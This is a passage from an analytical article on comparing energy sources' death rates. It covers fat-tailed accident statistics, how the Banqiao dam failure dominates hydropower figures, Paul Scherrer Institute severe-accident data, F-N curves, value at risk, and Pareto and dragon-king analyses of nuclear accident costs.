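|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47 | 79 | 159 |
| 100,000 | 52 | 102 | 275 |
| 1 million | 55 | 125 | 460 |
| No limit | 60 | infinite | infinite |

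Raising the assumed worst case a hundredfold increases the mean by only about 17% if α is 1.2, but nearly triples it if α is 0.8.

### Hydropower with and without Banqiao

Hydropower is the clearest real example of one accident determining an energy source's death rate. Workers finished the Banqiao dam in Henan province, China, in 1952. According to San José State University, its designers meant it to withstand a 1,000-year flood, which they put at 0.53 metres of rain in three days. In August 1975, Typhoon Nina brought far more rain. Banqiao and 61 other dams collapsed, as water from failed reservoirs overwhelmed dams downstream. Many people drowned, and many others died later of hunger and disease.

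Without the Banqiao dam failure, Our World in Data's hydropower rate would be 0.04 deaths per TWh instead of 1.3. All other hydropower accidents from 1965 to 2021 killed about 5,000 people in total, so none of them can have been more than 3% as deadly as Banqiao. An analyst looking in July 1975, the month before the dam failed, at the accidents since 1965 would have found nothing comparable.

The disaster would also have been hard to predict from Banqiao's design standard. If a flood too large for the dam came once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of one in its first 23 years was about 2%. The engineers may have underestimated the rain. But the world has thousands of large dams, and among every thousand built to that standard, about one a year should face a flood it can't handle. A failure somewhere is therefore unsurprising, even though it was unlikely at Banqiao.

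The death toll is also disputed. The World of Chinese's *Dam in Distress* (2019) gives 26,000 as the official figure and calls it an underestimate. Business Insider's *California's dam crisis highlights the surprisingly deadly history of hydroelectric power* reports that the flood killed about 85,000 people, or 220,000 to 230,000 including later deaths from disease and famine. The table shows each toll plus the 5,000 deaths from other accidents, divided by the world's hydropower output from 1965 to 2021.

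| Deaths attributed to Banqiao | Origin of the toll | Hydropower deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|
| None | Banqiao left out | 0.04 |
| 26,000 | Official records | 0.22 |
| 85,000 | Business Insider, flood deaths | 0.65 |
| 171,000 | Our World in Data | 1.3 |
| 230,000 | Business Insider, with disease and famine | 1.7 |

Even with the official toll, hydropower's death rate is about six times higher than it would be without Banqiao. Whichever toll is used, the rate stays below the published rate for gas, 2.8 deaths per TWh.

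### How the choice of years changes the rate

Sovacool and colleagues based their hydropower rate on a record that starts in 1990, so it excludes the 1975 Banqiao dam failure. For periods ending in 2021, the rate is about 0.04 deaths per TWh or less if the period starts after 1975, and at least 1.3 if it starts in any year from 1965 to 1975. Moving the start by one year, from 1975 to 1976, therefore lowers the rate more than thirtyfold. Coal's rate could not change this way, because air pollution kills people every year.

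Ritchie's decision to start in 1965 is defensible, but choosing a start date to include a known disaster raises the death rate, just as starting after the disaster lowers it. A fairer rule is to set the dates before looking at the accidents, for instance by using every year with reliable figures for electricity output.

The choice of period also changes how much electricity the deaths are divided by. Business Insider reports that Banqiao raises hydropower's rate to 54.7 deaths per 10 TWh, or about 5.5 per TWh, more than four times Our World in Data's figure. Even with a toll of 230,000, total output would have to be about 42,000 TWh to give that rate, which is less than a third of the world's hydropower output from 1965 to 2021. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from dividing deaths from the same disaster by less electricity.

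A dataset can cover the right years and still omit a disaster that was kept secret. The online magazine Big Think writes that the Chinese Communist Party suppressed public accounts of the 1975 Banqiao dam failure for more than ten years. Someone compiling hydropower accidents in 1980 would probably have missed it, even though it was the largest.

### Whether Banqiao's deaths belong to electricity

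China built the Banqiao Dam for flood control and irrigation as well as electricity, which is a reason to leave its failure out of hydropower's death rate or to attribute only part of the toll to electricity. Dividing the 171,000 deaths equally among the three purposes would lower the rate to about 0.45 deaths per TWh. An equal split is arbitrary, but a better one is hard to find because the same dam and reservoir served all three purposes.

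Some of the victims might have died in the typhoon even without the dam. The dam may also have saved lives by holding back smaller floods in earlier years, and deaths per TWh doesn't account for those lives. Many of the dams that collapsed that week were small and not built mainly for power. Anyone who counts them against hydropower should, to be consistent, also count failures of other flood-control dams, which may have produced no electricity.

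However, a large hydropower dam threatens the people below it because, like Banqiao, it holds back an enormous amount of water. A reservoir built only for electricity could fail in the same way. Banqiao is therefore relevant evidence for someone deciding whether to build a dam above a city, whatever Banqiao was built for.

Big Think gives a different reason for not blaming hydropower, attributing the disaster to the incompetence of China's communist government. But people could say much the same about Chernobyl, where a badly designed Soviet reactor had no containment structure and officials withheld information from nearby residents. A technology's safety depends partly on competent management. It would be reasonable to exclude both disasters when estimating the risk in a well-run country today, or to include both when estimating the world average, but excluding only one would bias the comparison.

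### Records that contain a giant accident

According to the fat-tail argument, a record is usually, but not always, too optimistic. Taleb writes that the error in a small sample can go "downward or upward". In the worked example, a third of the records included an accident with more than 1,000 deaths, and those records had an average of 108, almost twice the true mean.

Hydropower after Banqiao is probably in that position, at least for a while. Its death rate for 1965 to 1975 would have been more than 6 deaths per TWh even if dams had produced as much electricity per year then as they did on average up to 2021. They produced less, so the true rate was higher. The cumulative rate has fallen since, mainly because the same deaths are divided by more electricity.

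One event in 57 years is weak evidence of how often to expect a disaster like Banqiao. For a single observed event, the standard 95% interval for the expected number of events is about 0.025 to 5.6. If each such event killed 171,000 people, hydropower's true rate over the period could have been anywhere from about 0.07 to 7 deaths per TWh. The published rate of 1.3 is a reasonable central figure, but the data are also compatible with hydropower being almost as safe as wind or more than twice as deadly as gas.

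That range also shows why the figure of 0.04 is a poor estimate of hydropower's total risk. The figure is a useful measure of ordinary accidents, but using it for total risk means assuming that a disaster like the one that has already happened is impossible.

An average death rate is hard to correct for missing disasters without knowing whether the record already includes a giant accident. The nuclear record includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, the industry's two largest accidents. If those two are already about as bad as accidents get, multiplying the nuclear rate by a standard factor for missing disasters would overstate the risk.

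### Uncertainty and a high death rate

Someone who trusts the average can also reply, correctly, that the argument shows only that the true death rate is uncertain, not that it is high. A fat-tailed source usually produces a record with no catastrophes, but so does a safe one. To claim that nuclear power is more dangerous than its record suggests, a critic needs other evidence, such as a tail distribution fitted to accident data or an engineering study of how a reactor could fail.

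Still, uncertainty about a tail usually raises the expected toll. The mean is 110 deaths if α is 1.1 and 43 if α is 1.3. If both values are equally likely, the expected toll is about 77, compared with 60 if α is known to be 1.2, because the mean rises more when α falls towards 1 than it drops when α rises by the same amount. Taleb similarly argues that doubt about the parameters should make people assume a fatter tail.

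In the example of the two imaginary sources, the analyst put the odds at 60:40 in favour of the safer one after a quiet record of 100 accidents. The expected toll is therefore 0.6 × 36 + 0.4 × 60, or about 46 deaths per accident. That is about a quarter more than the record's average of 36, which is worth correcting for but hardly alarming. An analyst who started out more worried would reach a higher figure from the same record.

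Strata of the World replies more directly that nuclear power would be "overwhelmingly safer" than fossil fuels even with a Chernobyl every year, assuming each one killed 4,000 people. Reactors produced an average of about 1,700 TWh a year from 1965 to 2021, so an annual Chernobyl would add about 2.4 deaths per TWh. That is a tenth of the published rate for coal but only slightly below the rate for gas. At 60,000 deaths each, the highest toll in the reports from the early 2000s, the accidents would add 35 deaths per TWh and put nuclear power above coal. The bigger problem is that the blog's test makes accidents more frequent but no larger, whereas the argument from fat tails is about a single accident much larger than Chernobyl.

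The post's more persuasive point is that any disaster-risk argument for banning nuclear power would also justify banning hydropower. The four steps apply to any source with a fat tail, and hydropower is the only one that has already had a disaster with more than 100,000 deaths by most estimates.

Whether this error could change the ranking depends on its size. In the worked example, the quiet records understate the mean by a factor of about 1.7. Correcting an error of that size would raise nuclear power's rate from 0.03 to about 0.05 deaths per TWh, but the rate would have to be about 100 times higher to match that of gas. Even with an α of 1 and a limit of a million deaths, the true mean is only about twice the average of a typical record of 100 accidents. A hundredfold error would require either a kind of disaster that doesn't follow the pattern of the smaller ones or a record with only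 a handful of accidents, and Our World in Data's nuclear rate is based on two accidents.

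## The case for reporting several measures of risk side by side

Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, among them Stefan Hirschberg, Peter Burgherr and Matteo Spada, have compared energy accidents since the 1990s. They report each source's expected deaths per unit of energy alongside a measure of its worst accidents because, as the institute's *Accident Risk Assessment* puts it, "no single aspect can provide the full picture".

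Burgherr and Hirschberg (2014), in *Comparative risk assessment of severe accidents in the energy sector*, found that Western hydropower, nuclear power and newer renewables had the lowest fatality rates. But the worst possible single accidents were by far the largest for nuclear power and hydropower, and very small for wind and solar. They concluded that no technology is best or worst in every respect.

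A correct average already includes rare disasters, weighted by their probability. The worst case therefore adds information only for people who distrust the average or who think 10,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 10,000 deaths in separate ones.

### The accident database

The institute's comparisons rest on its Energy-related Severe Accident Database, or ENSAD, which merges industrial databases, technical reports and news reports from around the world. An accident is severe if it passes any one of seven thresholds:

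- at least 5 deaths
- at least 10 injuries
- at least 200 people evacuated
- an extensive ban on eating local food
- a release of more than 10,000 tonnes of hydrocarbons
- a forced clean-up of at least 25 square kilometres of land or water
- a loss of at least $5 million in 2000 prices

In practice, most of the comparisons use only the threshold of five deaths, because records of deaths are more complete than records of injuries or losses. The nuclear accident at Fukushima, with one known radiation death, would not qualify on immediate deaths, even though its evacuation far exceeded the threshold of 200 people.

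ENSAD covers the whole fuel chain, from exploration and mining to transport, power generation and waste. Burgherr, Eckle and Hirschberg (2011) explain in *Final Report on Severe Accident Risks including Key Indicators* that power plants account for only a small part of the accident risk from fossil fuels. The deadliest oil accident in the database is the 1987 collision of a ferry with a tanker in the Philippines, which killed 4,386 people. Most of the world's oil doesn't go to power plants, so the researchers convert all the fuel's energy into the electricity it could have produced, usually assuming 35% efficiency.

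The same approach doesn't work for nuclear power, because Chernobyl is the only reactor accident in the database with at least five immediate deaths. The researchers instead use a simplified probabilistic safety assessment, which calculates accident frequencies from the failure rates of parts, people and barriers. For newer renewables, they combine data, models and expert judgement, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *Risk Assessment*. Their tables therefore include both counted and calculated deaths.

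### How to read an F-N curve

An F-N curve is a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. The number of deaths, N, is on the horizontal axis, and the frequency, F, is on the vertical axis:

F(N) = accidents per GWe-year × chance that an accident kills at least N people

If a source's curve passes through 0.001 at 100 deaths, an accident that kills 100 or more people happens about once every 1,000 GWe-years. The curve can never rise from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 1,000 people also kills at least 100.

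Adding up the frequencies gives the average:

expected deaths per GWe-year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

Two different curves can have the same sum. For example, source A might have an accident every 100 GWe-years that kills 10 people, while source B has one every 100,000 GWe-years that kills 10,000. Both average 0.1 deaths per GWe-year. A's curve is flat at 0.01 up to 10 deaths, then drops to zero. B's curve starts a thousand times lower but stays flat up to 10,000 deaths. After 1,000 GWe-years, A would probably have had about 10 accidents, while B would have a 99% chance of having had none.

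Both axes are usually logarithmic, so a Pareto tail is again a straight line. But readers can't judge the average from a logarithmic graph by eye, because a stretch near the bottom that looks negligible may account for much of the expected toll.

It also helps to know which parts of a curve come from real accidents. Burgherr and colleagues draw a solid line up to the deadliest accident on record and a dashed line beyond it. For fossil fuels, the dashed part comes from a Pareto distribution fitted to the larger accidents. The nuclear curve comes from an engineering model.

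### Severe accidents from 1969 to 2000

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comparing Nuclear Accident Risks with Those from Other Energy Sources* (2010) uses ENSAD data on 1,870 accidents that each killed at least five people. Only one of these accidents was nuclear, and together they caused 81,258 immediate deaths. The agency separates OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, from the rest of the world.

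| Energy source | Deaths per GWe-year, OECD | Deaths per GWe-year, elsewhere | Accidents, OECD | Accidents, elsewhere | Deaths, OECD | Deaths, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, without China | 0.157 | 0.597 | 75 | 102 | 2,259 | 4,831 |
| Coal, China | – | 6.169 (1994–1999) | – | 1,044 | – | 18,017 |
| Oil | 0.132 | 0.897 | 165 | 232 | 3,713 | 16,505 |
| Natural gas | 0.085 | 0.111 | 90 | 45 | 1,043 | 1,000 |
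| Liquefied petroleum gas | 1.957 | 14.896 | 59 | 46 | 1,905 | 2,016 |
| Hydropower | 0.003 | 10.285 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 29,924 |
| Nuclear | – | 0.048 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 31 |

The agency's table gives the 18,017 coal deaths as the total for all non-OECD countries, but its columns add up only if that figure covers China alone.

Countries outside the OECD had 79% of the accidents and 89% of the deaths. Their death rate was about four times the OECD rate for coal, even without China, and seven times for oil, but only slightly higher for natural gas. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in regulation and safety culture. The gap is probably wider than the table suggests, because poorer countries keep less complete records. In China, 819 of the 1,044 recorded coal accidents happened from 1994 to 1999, when better official statistics were available, which suggests that many accidents in other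 years are missing.

Hydropower has the widest gap, with a death rate more than 3,000 times as high outside the OECD as inside it. That ratio is very unreliable, because the OECD figure depends on a single accident, the 1976 failure of the Teton dam in the United States, and the non-OECD figure depends mostly on Banqiao. The agency's text attributes all 29,924 deaths to one incident in China, although its table lists ten accidents. Burgherr and colleagues put the toll from Banqiao and the nearby Shimantan dam at 26,000, close to the official count. Even with 1,870 accidents in the database, the average depends heavily on the largest one, whose toll experts dispute. With Our World in Data's estimate of 171,000 instead, hydropower's rate outside the OECD would be about 60 deaths per GWe-year, and the total for all energy sources would nearly triple.

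The nuclear rate is just as sensitive to the way deaths are counted. The 31 deaths at Chernobyl are immediate deaths. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also gives estimates of 9,000 to 33,000 later deaths over 70 years, and the higher estimate relies on the linear no-threshold model. Including these deaths would raise the nuclear rate outside the OECD from 0.048 deaths per GWe-year, the lowest in that column, to between 14 and 51, one of the highest. The agency considers it wrong to apply this rate to OECD reactors, which have safer designs and stricter regulators.

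### The reactor with the best average and the worst maximum

The institute's comparison of OECD countries for 1970 to 2020 uses two measures, the fatality rate and the largest number of deaths in a single accident. Spada and Burgherr (2023), in *Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition*, found that the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), the newest reactor design they considered, had the lowest fatality rate of any technology. An older pressurised water reactor had a higher rate than hydrogen, which was similar to wind. However, the two reactors had the highest maximum deaths. Coal had the next highest, because of an explosion at the Soma mine in Turkey that killed 301 people in 2014.

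Nuclear power's place on the second measure depends on a difference in method. The maximum for coal counts people who died in a real accident, while the nuclear maximum is a modelled estimate for an accident that has never happened and includes cancer deaths decades later. When Burgherr and colleagues tested their model on the largest release from an EPR at an American site, a more detailed program gave 141 early deaths and 19,400 later deaths. If only observed, immediate deaths counted, nuclear power's worst accident anywhere would be Chernobyl, with about a tenth of the toll at Soma.

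Hydropower can look much safer when judged by past accidents than by models. Its worst accidents in OECD countries since 1970 have been small, so it does well on observed maximum deaths. But a model of the sudden failure of a large Swiss dam gives between 7,125 and 11,050 deaths if nobody downstream gets a warning, and 2 to 27 if they have two hours to leave. The higher range is close to the modelled maximum for an older Swiss reactor. Spada and Burgherr note that models can put hydropower in a similar range to that reactor despite hydropower's much better record.

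The 2011 report gives numbers for both measures and for a third, the average size of accidents above a high threshold. For fossil fuels and non-OECD hydropower, the threshold is the death toll that accidents exceed once every 20,000 GWe-years. At their average output since 1965, the world's reactors would take about a century to generate that much electricity.

| Energy source | Expected deaths per GWe-year | High threshold or maximum | Average deaths beyond it |
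|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, OECD | 0.072 | 120 | 198 |
| Natural gas, OECD | 0.050 | 77 | 274 |
| Oil, non-OECD | 1.7 | 3,834 | 15,365 |
| Hydropower, non-OECD | 2.1 | 22,982 | 48,476 |
| Hydropower, non-OECD, without Banqiao | 0.95 | 3,125 | 15,231 |
| Older reactor, Switzerland | 0.007 | 10,240 (modelled maximum) | – |
| EPR, Switzerland | 0.00001 | 48,800 (modelled maximum) | – |
| Onshore wind, Germany | 0.002 | 5 (expert judgement) | – |

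The numbers in the third column are for accidents of very different likelihood. An accident with 48,800 deaths can't happen more often than the expected deaths divided by 48,800, or the expected deaths would exceed the figure in the table. For the EPR, that means less than once every 4 billion GWe-years, assuming both figures count the same deaths. For the older reactor, it means less than once every 1.4 million. Comparing either with a coal accident expected once every 20,000 GWe-years makes nuclear power look worse than a comparison at equal frequency would. But nobody can check a frequency of once every 4 billion GWe-years against experience.

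The EPR has both a low average and a high maximum because its designers made a large release less likely but not less harmful. Hirschberg (2016), in *Consequences of accidents in the energy sector*, likewise reports that the expected risk is much lower than for current plants but that the worst accident could be substantially worse. The maximum is higher partly because a more powerful reactor has more radioactive material to release.

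Spada and Burgherr's paper is the latest of these comparisons, but its nuclear figures come from the 2014 paper by Burgherr and Hirschberg. Its fossil fuel rates may also be too low. The paper lists 65,621 GWe-years of output from coal over 51 years, whereas the death rates for 1969 to 2000 imply about 14,400 over those 32 years. Forgetting to convert heat into electricity would explain the difference almost exactly. Correcting such an error would raise coal's rates, so the EPR would still rank first.

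### Why coal looks safer in these tables

Severe accidents in the OECD coal chain kill 0.157 people per GWe-year, or about 0.02 per TWh. Coal's published death rate in Europe is 24.6 per TWh, more than a thousand times as high. Nearly all of the difference is air pollution from plants working normally, which an accident database doesn't cover. In the 2011 figures, OECD coal is about 10 times as deadly as the older Swiss reactor, while in the usual death-rate table coal is nearly 900 times as deadly as nuclear power.

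The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency cites an estimate that fine particles in outdoor air caused 960,000 early deaths in 2000, with energy responsible for about 30% of the pollution. Energy's share would be roughly 290,000 deaths in one year, more than three times the immediate deaths from all the severe accidents in the agency's 32-year comparison. Hirschberg also found that normal operation kills far more people than severe accidents do.

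Comparisons of severe accidents also leave out small ones. Spada and Burgherr found 57 fatal wind power accidents, which killed 61 people, or 0.072 deaths per GWe-year. They then multiplied this rate by 5%, their estimate of the share of accidents with at least five deaths, to compare it with fossil fuel data that exclude smaller accidents. This is a fair way to compare severe accidents, but it leaves out nearly all the deaths from wind power. A complete table therefore needs a column for routine deaths as well as the average and maximum for severe accidents.

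### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks also try to estimate how bad a loss could be without relying on the single worst one in their records. Two of their usual tools are value at risk, the loss that only a given percentage of cases exceed, and expected shortfall, the average loss in those cases.

Suppose source A has had 100 accidents. Of these, 94 killed 10 people each, one killed 40, and the worst five killed 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Source B has the same record, except that its worst accident killed 9,000 people instead of 90.

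| Measure | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per accident | 13.3 | 102.4 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 40 | 40 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 70 | 1,852 |
| Historical maximum | 90 | 9,000 |

The value at risk is 40 deaths for both sources because exactly 5% of each source's accidents killed more than 40 people. It would still be 40 if B's worst accident had killed a million. The expected shortfall differs between the sources because it averages the deaths in each one's five worst accidents.

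*A Comparison of Risk Measures for Accidents in the Energy Sector* (Spada, Paraschiv and Burgherr, 2018) applied value at risk and expected shortfall to ENSAD data on oil, Chinese coal and German natural gas. Expected shortfall was clearly higher at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, but the two measures ranked the datasets in much the same order.

For oil, countries outside the OECD did worst at every level. The OECD and the European Union had similar results at the 90% level, but the OECD did worse in the extreme tail, where its deadliest accident killed 252 people and the EU's killed 167.

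The Chinese coal data give a better reason to report more than one level. At the 90% level, accidents were worse in 1994–1999 than in 2000–2008, but at the 99.9% level they were worse in the later period, a difference that an average alone could have hidden. Spada and colleagues suggest that the government's policy of moving production from small private mines to large ones made ordinary accidents less deadly while putting more workers at risk in an extreme one.

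For German gas, the measures were calculated separately for deaths, injuries and property damage. The three sets of results can't be ranked against each other because they have different units. The fatal accidents killed only 78 people in total.

Value at risk and expected shortfall nearly coincided at the 99.9% level. Spada and colleagues conclude that the choice between them hardly matters for the most extreme risks, but the agreement may only reflect a shortage of data. They calculated both measures directly from past accidents, and the worst 0.1% of the OECD's 187 oil accidents is less than one accident, so both measures were bound to fall near the historical maximum.

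### How each measure can mislead

The worst accident on record tends to be larger when the record is longer, so comparing wind accidents since 1996 with coal accidents since 1970 favors wind. But the shorter record is not enough to explain why wind accidents are so small.

A longer record can make the maximum less relevant to current risk. An explosion at the Courrières mine in France killed 1,099 people in 1906, so starting OECD coal data in that year would more than triple the maximum of 301. Burgherr and colleagues exclude such accidents because modern mines have different technology and usually fewer people underground. This is reasonable, but it makes the maximum depend on a judgement about which past disasters could still happen.

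Value at risk ignores whatever lies beyond it. Less obviously, both it and expected shortfall, when calculated per accident, can make a source look safer as it becomes more dangerous. If source B had another 100 accidents that killed 10 people each, its worst 5% would consist of ten accidents instead of five, and its expected shortfall would fall from 1,852 to 934. The threshold in the 2011 report avoids this by fixing the frequency per GWe-year, so extra small accidents don't dilute the large ones.

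For a Pareto distribution, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times the value at risk when α is above 1, and infinite, like the mean, when α is 1 or below. Expected shortfall calculated from past accidents is always finite, so it cannot show that the true value is infinite. It can also be much too low when α is above 1. In the earlier example, with a minimum of 10 deaths and an α of 1.2, the true expected shortfall for the worst 5% of accidents is about 730 deaths. Two-thirds of 100-accident records would contain no accident with more than 1,000 deaths, and in those the calculated figure would average only about 260.

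Fitting a distribution to the tail is an alternative, but it can imply physically implausible accidents. For coal outside the OECD and China, Burgherr and colleagues estimated a threshold of 990 deaths and an average of 2,554 deaths in accidents beyond it, although the worst accident from 1970 to 2008 killed 434 people. They prefer the observed maximum here, since few mines have thousands of people underground. They also advise caution for non-OECD oil, where the average beyond the threshold is about 3.5 times the toll of the ferry disaster.

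The choice of distribution also matters. *Comparative Risk Assessment for Fossil Energy Chains Using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2020), another study from the institute, compared six distributions for deaths in fossil fuel accidents from 1970 to 2016. The lognormal and the inverse Gaussian, which both have a finite mean and variance, usually fitted better than a generalised Pareto. This is fairly weak evidence against infinite expected shortfall for fossil fuels, because the test used all the severe accidents, and the many smaller ones largely determine the fit. The 2011 report had fitted its Pareto distribution only to the largest accidents. Neither kind of fit is possible for nuclear power, because ENSAD contains only one nuclear accident with five or more immediate deaths.

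## Whether the record of nuclear accidents shows a fat tail

Too few nuclear accidents have killed several people immediately for statisticians to fit a tail to the deaths, so they have used costs in dollars instead. An accident that kills nobody can still cost tens of millions of dollars, which gives them about a hundred events to analyze. Deaths may not follow the same pattern as costs.

The main studies all find a tail exponent, α, below 1, which would make the mean loss infinite. They are not fully independent, because they all use cost data that the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool helped compile. His first compilation, *The costs of failure* (Sovacool, 2008), covers 279 accidents across all energy sources.

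### The first estimates

Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, started with a list of 102 accidents from 1957 to 2011. They analysed only the 61 that cost more than $20 million, because smaller accidents seemed to have been included haphazardly. More than half of the smaller ones were American, and in one typical case a maintenance worker fell through an unmarked manhole.

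On logarithmic axes, the 61 losses lie fairly close to a straight line. Hofert and Wüthrich estimated α at 0.56, with a standard error of 0.07. The line bends at about $150 million, and their estimate for the 19 losses above that point was higher, at 0.79. Both estimates are below 1, so they concluded that no insurer could offer unlimited cover against nuclear accidents for a finite premium. For the 443 reactors then in operation, they estimated a 1% chance each year of losses above $20 billion.

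Their data list Fukushima's loss as $28 billion, an early estimate that later work raised to $166 billion. The correction would change the tail little, because the formula for α uses the logarithm of each loss. The estimate of α for the 19 largest losses would fall only from 0.79 to about 0.73.

Sornette and colleagues, whose α of about 0.7 came from similar data, offer a reason why losses might follow a power law. In their model, an accident spreads to a further stage with probability β, and each stage multiplies the damage by a factor Λ. The chance of getting that far shrinks by a constant factor while the damage grows by a constant factor, which produces a Pareto tail with

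α = ln(1/β) / ln Λ

If β is 0.9 and Λ is 1.05, which match an engineering estimate of nuclear risk, α is about 2.2, so the mean and variance are both finite. If each stage multiplied the damage by 1.16 instead of 1.05, α would be about 0.7 and the mean would be infinite. A small error in estimating how damage escalates can therefore change the calculated mean from finite to infinite.

### A larger dataset

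*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a 2015 preprint by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, extended the list to 174 events from 1946 to 2014. An event qualified if it killed at least one person or did at least $50,000 of property damage anywhere in the nuclear fuel cycle, including mines, enrichment plants and waste sites. The cost of each event includes property damage, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. The list later grew to 216 events, of which 104 cost at least $20 million, the threshold for the main analysis.

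They preferred to measure severity in dollars rather than on the International Nuclear Event Scale, on which the International Atomic Energy Agency rates accidents from 1 to 7. Only about half of the 216 events have a rating, and the ratings match the costs poorly. Fukushima would need a rating between 10 and 11 to fit the usual relationship between rating and cost.

Events became much less frequent, falling from about 14 per 1,000 reactors in 1970 to about 4 just after Chernobyl according to the preprint's fitted curves, with no clear decline since. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor per year for 2014. With 388 reactors running, that means roughly one event a year worldwide with a loss above $20 million.

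### Smaller typical losses and larger extremes

The distribution of losses changed around 1980, and Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the industry was responding to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. The median loss fell from $283 million for the 44 events before 1980 to $77 million for the 59 events after it, but the tail grew fatter. It fell away exponentially before 1980 and followed a Pareto distribution with an α of about 0.55 afterwards.

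The fall in the median may partly reflect better reporting of small accidents, as the preprint acknowledges. Better reporting wouldn't explain the fatter tail, since adding small events makes the tail look thinner. Wheatley and colleagues raise the possibility that better safety systems suppress moderate accidents but lead to occasional enormous ones.

The evidence for a fatter tail is weaker than the evidence for a lower median, because it comes mainly from Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at the Monju reactor in Tsuruga, Japan. The costliest event before 1980 was an $8.2 billion loss at Rocky Flats in the United States. If an α of 0.55 had applied all along, there would have been about a one in five chance that none of the 44 early events cost more than that, so the absence of larger early losses may have been due to chance.

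### The chance of another Fukushima

With an α of 0.55, about 1 in 143 events above $20 million should cost at least as much as Fukushima. At the higher rate of 0.003 events per reactor per year, the chance of such a costly event is 0.8% per year. Wheatley and colleagues tried a model with an even fatter tail for the largest losses, which raised the chance to 1.3% per year, or about 50% within 50 years.

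That figure became the preprint's headline result, but it rests on the more pessimistic assumptions. With the lower event rate and the ordinary Pareto tail, the chance is about 0.5% per year, and the cumulative chance would take nearly 130 years to reach 50%. The published version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), gives 60 to 150 years. A newsletter summary, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), adds that such estimates have a standard error of about 50%.

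The assumptions matter even more for larger losses. In the preprint, the total annual loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded ranges from $54 billion to $332 billion.

### Dragon kings

The model with the fatter tail is meant to capture what Sornette calls dragon kings, extreme events larger than a power law fitted to the smaller events would predict, presumably because they have a different mechanism. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* gives Paris as an example, because it is much bigger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest.

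The clearest sign of dragon kings among nuclear accidents is in the amounts of radiation released. Wheatley and colleagues used the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, which scores a release of R terabecquerels as

M = log₁₀(20R)

A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second, and each point on the scale means ten times as much radioactivity. Four accidents score between 7 and 8: Chernobyl (8.0), Three Mile Island (7.9), Fukushima (7.5) and Kyshtym (7.3). No other accident scores much above 5, so the smallest of these four releases was more than 100 times as large as the fifth largest.

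If the releases follow a power law, their scores follow an exponential distribution. Wheatley and colleagues tested this on the 15 accidents with scores above 3.5 by comparing two models. In the first, all 15 scores come from one exponential distribution. In the second, most do, but some belong to a separate bell-shaped cluster. The second model fitted significantly better (p = 0.04). Its cluster is centred at 7.7, and each of the four largest accidents has at least a 94% chance of belonging to it. The chance for the fifth largest is practically zero.

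Fifteen accidents are very few for a test like this. *Multiple Outlier Detection* reports an even lower p-value of 0.01 for the top 15 scores, but 0.06 for the top 20, and several other tests found no outliers. In simulations with 15 points and no real outliers, this test still found outliers 16% of the time at a setting that should have limited false alarms to 10%. Choosing a cluster as the alternative hypothesis also makes most sense to someone who has already seen that the four points are close together.

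Kyshtym was a weapons site, so it may not belong in a record of nuclear power. The scale also treats all radioactivity alike, whether or not it reaches anyone. By this measure, Three Mile Island released about 80% as much as Chernobyl, yet it cost only $2.8 billion in the preprint. Fukushima released less than Three Mile Island but cost 60 times as much.

The evidence of dragon kings is weaker for costs. The preprint's test on the three largest losses since 1980 gave p-values of about 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection* reports lower p-values from some tests, but warns that all of them depend heavily on using the right distribution for the ordinary events. If that distribution has a somewhat fatter tail than assumed, a test designed for a 10% false-positive rate can have a rate of 30% to 50%.

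If dragon kings are real, small accidents are little help in judging how bad the largest can be. This would undermine the usual method of estimating a tail, which uses small events to predict large ones. But engineers might also be able to find the mechanism behind the largest accidents and block it.

### How the mean depends on the worst case

An α below 1 implies an infinite mean, but no accident can cost an infinite amount. Wheatley and colleagues therefore calculated the mean loss with a ceiling. For losses between a minimum u₁ and a maximum u₂, the mean is

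mean = [α / (1 − α)] × [u₂^(1−α) − u₁^(1−α)] / [u₁^(−α) − u₂^(−α)]

The table uses a minimum of $20 million. The second column comes from this formula with an α of 0.55. The third comes from the dragon-king model, in which α drops to 0.4 for losses above $1.1 billion.

| Largest possible loss | Mean loss per event, α of 0.55 | Mean loss per event, dragon-king model |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Fukushima ($166 billion) | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
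| 10 times Fukushima ($1.7 trillion) | $4.0 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 100 times Fukushima ($17 trillion) | $11 billion | $20 billion |

The preprint's table seems to have the labels of its two models swapped, since the figures listed for the dragon-king model match the other model's formula. The widely quoted average of $1.5 billion a year therefore appears to assume dragon kings.

Because there is about one event a year, each figure is also a rough estimate of the world's average annual loss. Raising the ceiling tenfold multiplies the mean by almost three with an α of 0.55 and by more than three and a half in the dragon-king model. The ceiling can't be determined from the accident data. Wheatley and colleagues point out that New York and Zurich are both fairly close to nuclear plants, and that losing either city could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

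These means are not obviously higher than the average of the recorded losses. In the preprint's figures, the 59 losses since 1980 average at least $3.7 billion, mostly because of Fukushima. With an α of 0.55, the fitted mean exceeds that average only if an accident could cost more than about eight times as much as Fukushima. The tail may well be fat, but the record already includes one of its rare, very large accidents, as hydropower's record does with Banqiao.

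### How few accidents determine the tail

The next table gives approximate 95% ranges for α, calculated from the standard errors.

| Study | Losses used | Estimated α | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofert and Wüthrich | 61 above $20 million | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.71 |
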